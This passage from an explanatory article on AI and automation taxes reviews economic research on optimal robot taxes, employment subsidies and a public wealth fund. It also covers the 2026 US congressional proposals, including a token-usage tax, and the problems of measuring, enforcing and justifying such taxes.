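The subsidy's effect on investment also depends on timing. At full employment, it leads workers to consume more, so the central bank raises interest rates and firms invest less. In a slump, it encourages investment because firms expect more customers. Fornaro and Wolf therefore want governments to set it carefully.

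They assume that the subsidy is too small to change which tasks firms automate. But where wages exceed the opportunity cost of labour, the subsidy is meant to change that decision. The claims adjuster costs her employer $4,050 a month and could earn $3,000 elsewhere, and software could do her work for $3,500. A subsidy of $1,050 brings her cost down to $3,000, so the insurer keeps her. A tax of $1,050 on the software would also save her job. But the insurer employs too few adjusters at $4,050 each, and only the subsidy gives it a reason to hire more.

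The drawback of the subsidy is its cost. In the seven-firm example, either a tax of 0.30 on each automated task or a subsidy of 0.30 for each remaining worker holds automation at 35%. The tax raises 0.105 per task-position, while the subsidy costs 0.195, much of it for jobs that were not at risk of automation. A strong union might also take part of the subsidy as higher pay.

Payroll taxes account for part of the gap between wages and opportunity cost, and cutting them would remove that part directly. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo concluded that the US tax code favours automation because it taxes labour more heavily than equipment and software. They prefer correcting those taxes to adding an automation tax, which they treat as a fallback. In August 2026, Bill Gates similarly complained that the tax system "nudges you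 toward replacing people with machines" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

Almost everyone in this debate wants a neutral tax code, Leddy notes in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, but they mean different things by it. The Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favours lower taxes on investment, wants every kind of investment to get the same treatment. It therefore opposes excluding only data centres from bonus depreciation, which lets businesses deduct the whole cost of equipment in the first year. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), which generally favours higher taxes on wealth, wants neutrality between machines and people and would change the depreciation rules to get it.

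Firms also deduct wages immediately, so the immediate deduction for machines does not by itself favour machines over workers. The bias arises because payroll and income taxes then fall on the wage, while almost no tax falls on a machine that earns only a normal return. Slower deductions for machines would offset that bias, but they would also raise the tax on machines that replace no workers.

### What the research on robot taxes recommends

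Public-finance economists start with a presumption against taxing machines. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax goods that firms use to make other goods, even if all its other taxes distort behaviour. It does better to let firms produce as much as they can and to redistribute afterwards. The proof assumes the government can tax different kinds of worker at different rates.

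Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) base their argument in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* on the fact that real governments can see people's incomes but not their abilities. Suppose a government tops up the pay of routine workers, whom robots can replace. An engineer could work a few hours a week, report the same low income and collect the same top-up. A robot tax narrows the gap between the two groups' hourly pay, which makes this less attractive and lets the government be more generous to routine workers.

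The best robot tax in their 2020 revision is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, compared with an existing effective rate they estimate at 1.8%. It falls to 2.2% in the next decade and 0.6% in the one after. It then drops to zero, because by that time the workers who chose their occupations before the robots arrived have retired. Younger people can still choose, and too much support for routine work would discourage them from learning other skills. The government has to commit to this schedule, because in every later decade it would be tempted to tax robots again to help whoever was then in routine jobs.

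Rebelo and colleagues also reject the popular argument, made by Gates in 2017, for taxing robots to replace the tax revenue lost from workers. In their model, automation increases output and total tax revenue, so the government has no shortfall to cover. Revenue might not rise if AI moved most income from wages to lightly taxed capital.

Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning take a more general approach in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, deriving a formula that depends on a few measurable quantities. According to Rebelo and colleagues, Costinot and Werning also find that small, positive robot taxes are best, and they identify conditions under which the tax should fall as automation spreads.

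These taxes are much smaller than those from the layoff model. AI costs 0.3 of a wage in the seven-firm example, so a tax of 0.30 doubles its price, and a tax of 0.65 more than triples it. Even Beraja and Zorzi's tax, which corrects for missing credit, peaks at about 7%. Part of the difference comes from the example's harsh assumption that displaced workers recover only 30% of their wages. The rest arises because most of this research is about how to redistribute income at the lowest cost and assumes that everyone who wants work can find it.

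### A fund that owns part of the machines

If most income goes to capital, a government can give everyone some capital. Imas would do this through a sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund that pays dividends to citizens, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does with oil money. The dividends would sustain consumer spending. Citizens would not be allowed to sell their stakes, because some would otherwise sell in an emergency or fall for a scam, and then have neither wages nor capital.

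The proposal addresses both ways Imas thinks AI could shrink an economy. Its fund would give people money to spend if there are too few customers, and hold assets on their behalf if there is too little saving. It would do little about over-automation, because an insurer deciding whether to replace a clerk with software would still compare the software's price with the clerk's wage.

Imas prefers the fund to taxes on AI companies, which might discourage innovation. Alaska financed its fund with oil revenue, but a government without such a windfall would have to raise taxes, borrow or take the shares from their owners. In Imas's extreme example, the fund would also need to own roughly 55% of all capital and pay out everything it earned, because workers need transfers of about 52% of output to prevent a collapse and owners receive 95% of output.

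Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, published in June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* reports that the fund could make annual payments to Americans. A tax that companies expected to pay only once would not change their later decisions, but investors may suspect that a government that has taken half the stock of three companies could do so again.

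### The bills of 2026

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, called for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Members of Congress have made more specific proposals.

The proposal closest to an automation tax is H.R. 10044, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representative Greg Casar introduced on August 6. Its stated purpose is "to impose a tax on artificial intelligence token usage" and to set up a Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. Tokens are the small units of text by which AI companies measure usage. The House referred the bill to its committees on education and the workforce and on taxation.

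Large AI companies would pay a tax on either the value of the tokens they sell or their AI revenue, whichever tax is higher. Osmonbekov reports that the rates would start at 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue while unemployment is 5% or less, and increase as unemployment rises. According to Representative Casar's release *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the money would create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care, and the tax would save jobs by helping to offset the tax break for automating them.

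At its starting rates, the bill would save very few jobs. If AI suppliers passed on the whole 3%, AI in the seven-firm example would cost 0.309 of a wage instead of 0.30, and firms would automate 64% of their tasks instead of 65%. Even the 10% that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his firm would pay would lower that share only to 62%. At these rates the bill is a way to pay for public jobs, which do address idle labour, provided that what people produce in them is worth more than their time.

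Linking the tax to unemployment makes sense in principle, because an automated task does more harm when displaced workers can't find other jobs. Taxing the use of AI also has an advantage over taxing the purchase of machines, because a firm that installed AI in a boom would pay the higher rate if it was still using it in a slump. But unemployment is a crude trigger. A recession caused by oil prices would raise the tax on AI, and when discouraged people stop looking for work, as some may have done in 2026, the unemployment rate falls, which would keep the tax low.

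The table compares the bill with other proposals from the same months. Leddy describes the two proposals on data centres. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) announces a trust fund for workers, and Bramwell (2026), in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, covers the taxes that would fund it.

| Sponsor | What the proposal taxes | Main use of the money | Failure it comes closest to |
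|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | AI tokens or revenue | Public jobs | Idle labour and weak demand |
| Wyden (August) | Data-centre operators' receipts, plus an end to their tax breaks | Undecided, with priority for people AI harms | Tax bias |
| Salinas | Data centres' electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, housing, clean-up, infrastructure | None of the four |
| Kelly | AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies | Worker programmes, higher unemployment benefits | Missing insurance |
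| Sanders | Stock of the largest AI companies | Payments to Americans | None; it addresses fairness |

Representative Andrea Salinas expects the electricity tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which is less than 0.01% of US output. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution doubt more generally that a tax on AI would achieve what its supporters hope. Leddy reports that they think such a tax would slow adoption and might raise too little to help much with the national debt. They would reform the taxation of capital as a whole.

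### Measurement, relocation and lost productivity

A tax office that charges for each automated task has to know what counts as one. Rival firms can't observe each other's operations, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a government can demand payroll and purchasing records. Those records would show that an insurer bought software and that its staff shrank, but not that one caused the other. They also wouldn't reveal automation at a new insurer that has used AI from the start and never employed clerks. A tax based on layoffs would give that company an advantage over older ones.

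Tokens are easier to count. Casar argues in The American Prospect that AI companies already track them to bill their customers. Companies could redefine a token to pay less tax, but he says in an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog that taxing the higher of tokens and revenue is meant to prevent this. The harder problem is that tokens measure how much AI people use, while the harm depends on whom it replaces. A nurse who uses AI to write up notes pays the same rate as an insurer that has dismissed its clerks. For open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves, the bill taxes the user only if the model reduces workforce costs, so somebody still has to judge why the user runs it.

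Firms can also move. Leddy quotes the Tax Foundation's warning that the plans to end data centres' tax breaks could drive investment overseas, where the plans wouldn't apply. Scott Lincicome of the free-market Cato Institute also worries about blocking data centres, but he would still start by abolishing their subsidies because he expects companies to build the centres anyway.

A tax on the *use* of AI avoids some of this, because an insurer in Ohio would owe it whether the servers were in Ohio or Norway. But the insurer could hire a foreign company to handle its claims, and that company could use untaxed AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or a charge at the border, like those some governments plan or use for carbon. It would be much harder, though, for customs officers to work out how much AI went into a processed insurance claim than to weigh a shipment of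 steel.

The most serious objection is lost productivity. *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, argued that ageing economies need all the productivity growth they can get, and that discouraging investment in machinery was the last thing governments should do. The paper followed a decade of very slow productivity growth, and by October 2026 the Federal Reserve was describing productivity growth as strong, but the general point does not depend on growth being slow.

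A perfectly set tax is defensible because it blocks only automation that costs more than it is worth. That defence doesn't cover a flat tax on all AI, which also falls on uses that replace nobody and on research whose benefits spread to other companies. The usual theory of externalities says governments should subsidise such research.
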